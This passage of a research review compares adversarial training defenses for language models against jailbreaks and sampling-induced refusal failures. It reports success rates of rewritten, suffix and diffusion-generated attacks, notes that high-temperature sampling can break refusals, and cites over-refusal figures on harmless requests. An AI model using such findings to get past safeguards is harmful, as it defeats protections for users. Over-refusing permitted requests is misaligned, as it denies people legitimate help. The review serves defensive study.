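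Plain harmful requests are also discrete text, and the models trained only on continuous shifts complied with at most 2.5 percent of them, so the change from continuous to discrete inputs doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gaps. Most failures came from rewritten requests. One class of rewrites succeeded on 55 to 72.5 percent of requests, while suffix attacks succeeded on 5 to 12.5 percent. A small shift around the original wording probably doesn't reach the embeddings of a very different wording. Discrete training had the opposite weakness, protecting against the kind of rewording used in training but not against suffixes.

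This robustness came with over-refusal. Three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. The amount of over-refusal is also hard to predict. Three training runs of MixAT on Zephyr with different seeds were equally robust but answered 88.4, 74.0 and 62.8 percent of these requests. Attack results vary too, especially for partly robust models. Regenerating the attacks on one continuously trained Zephyr model gave worst-case figures of 70, 40 and 55 percent in three runs.

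### Revisions in 2026

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) tested these defenses on a new class of natural-sounding prompts written by a diffusion language model. The paper's own method, DAT, trains on such prompts and applies continuous shifts to them. The table shows attack success rates in percent for 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B. The first column gives results from sampling several answers to each plain request, and the third combines five classes of attack.

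| Training | Plain request, sampled | New prompts | Any of five classes | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Continuous only | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| MixAT with suffix attacks | 1 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| New prompts, no shift | 4 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| DAT | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

MixAT's advantage over continuous training was much smaller here than in the original comparison. Results for Qwen2.5-14B were similar, with worst-case rates of 93 percent for continuous training, 75 for MixAT and 18 for DAT.

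The fourth row shows that continuous shifts still add something that varied prompts don't. Without shifts, the model resisted the new prompts, but another class of attack succeeded on 88 percent of requests. With DAT, raising the number of training prompts for each harmful request from 1 to 16 reduced the success of the new attacks from 54 to 22 percent. This again suggests that missing wordings cause more of the failures than the step from continuous to discrete inputs. However, DAT had an advantage in the test because it trained on the class of prompts that broke the other defenses. Another new class might reveal gaps in DAT too.

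In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) instead gave more weight to the training examples on which the model did worst. This lowered the average attack success rate against CAPO-trained Mistral-7B from 44.1 to 20.6 percent. For one version of Llama-3-8B, the rate was zero, but the model answered only 65 percent of 40 harmless requests. Another version was about as useful as a model given ordinary continuous training, and its attack success rate was 4.5 percent instead of 6.25. These attack success rates are averages over four kinds of test prompt, so they are lower than worst-case rates would be.

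### Why a greedy test can miss failures

Even if refusal carries over to discrete prompts, it can still weaken when outputs are sampled. Soft-trained models showed a similar effect in mathematics, where they lost more accuracy under sampling than under greedy decoding.

Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99 percent of the time and "Sure" 1 percent of the time, and the first word decides whether it refuses. Greedy decoding always picks "Sorry", so a greedy test finds no failures. With sampling, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent responses is

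1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

The sampling temperature has a large effect on this result. With the same logits, the chances are:

| Sampling temperature | Failure in one response | At least one in 10 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2 | 9% | 62% | over 99.9% |

The calculation applies to one request with a fixed failure rate. A 1 percent average over many requests could also mean that the model always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others. Testing with greedy decoding would reveal that failure, and repeating the request would make no difference. How much sampling matters therefore depends on how failures are distributed across requests.

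### How often refusals change

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model then labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once across the 20 answers for 18 to 28 percent of prompts, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

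| Sampling temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

The first row should be zero, since greedy decoding involves no random choice. But small differences in GPU rounding can change the most probable token, and Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to only 17.6 percent of prompts. The labeling model also gave different labels to identical answers from Qwen 2.5 for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose label changed at temperature zero.

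Many of the changes were minor, since counting partial help as refusal reduced the average share of prompts with a changed label from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. In a closer look at Llama, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, and those about self-harm were the most stable. Full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0 percent, though Larsen suspects that some answers were too incoherent to help. So a higher temperature made refusals less predictable without making the models more compliant on average. But five seeds per temperature are too few to find rare failures. If a model fails at a constant rate of 1 percent, the chance of seeing a failure in even 20 answers is only 18 percent.

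Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, compared sampling with greedy decoding more directly. They gave 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, to seven models with up to 27 billion parameters. For every prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten samples at each of three temperatures. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9 percent of the samples were still refusals. Between 3 and 17 percent of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal at a temperature of 1, and between 15 and 38 percent did at 2.

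These failures seem to cluster on certain prompts. If the 8.1 percent of samples that were no longer refusals had been spread evenly, about 57 percent of prompts would have had at least one among ten. Incoherent samples explain part of the difference, because they count toward the 8.1 percent but not toward the observed share of prompts. Some of the refused prompts were also harmless, so a changed answer wasn't always a safety failure. The rates also depend on other decoder settings, since all the models sampled only from their more likely tokens. Llama 3.1 produced almost nothing but gibberish at a temperature of 2 with its default limit, so the researchers switched it to a different one.

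### Sampling after continuous training

Two of the studies of continuous training included repeated sampling. When Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues sampled several answers to each plain harmful request, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 33 percent of requests and the continuously trained version with none. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 27 percent to zero. Refusals learned on shifted embeddings therefore also carried over to sampled text, at least for requests in their original wording.

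Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers to each suffix attack on a MixAT-trained Llama-3-8B. As they raised the temperature, the average attack success rate stayed about the same, but more requests received at least one harmful answer. For example, if 20 of 100 requests always get a harmful answer under greedy decoding, and 40 get one half the time under sampling, the average success rate is 20 percent in both cases. But with ten samples, nearly all of those 40 requests would get at least one harmful answer.

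Howard and colleagues propose using greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse. Their program generates the first few tokens greedily and compares them with known openings of refusals. If they match, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature. At a temperature of 2, this raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9 to 98.3 percent, and made other answers only 2 to 4 percent slower. The method can't add a refusal where greedy decoding would comply, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks that already work on the greedy model.
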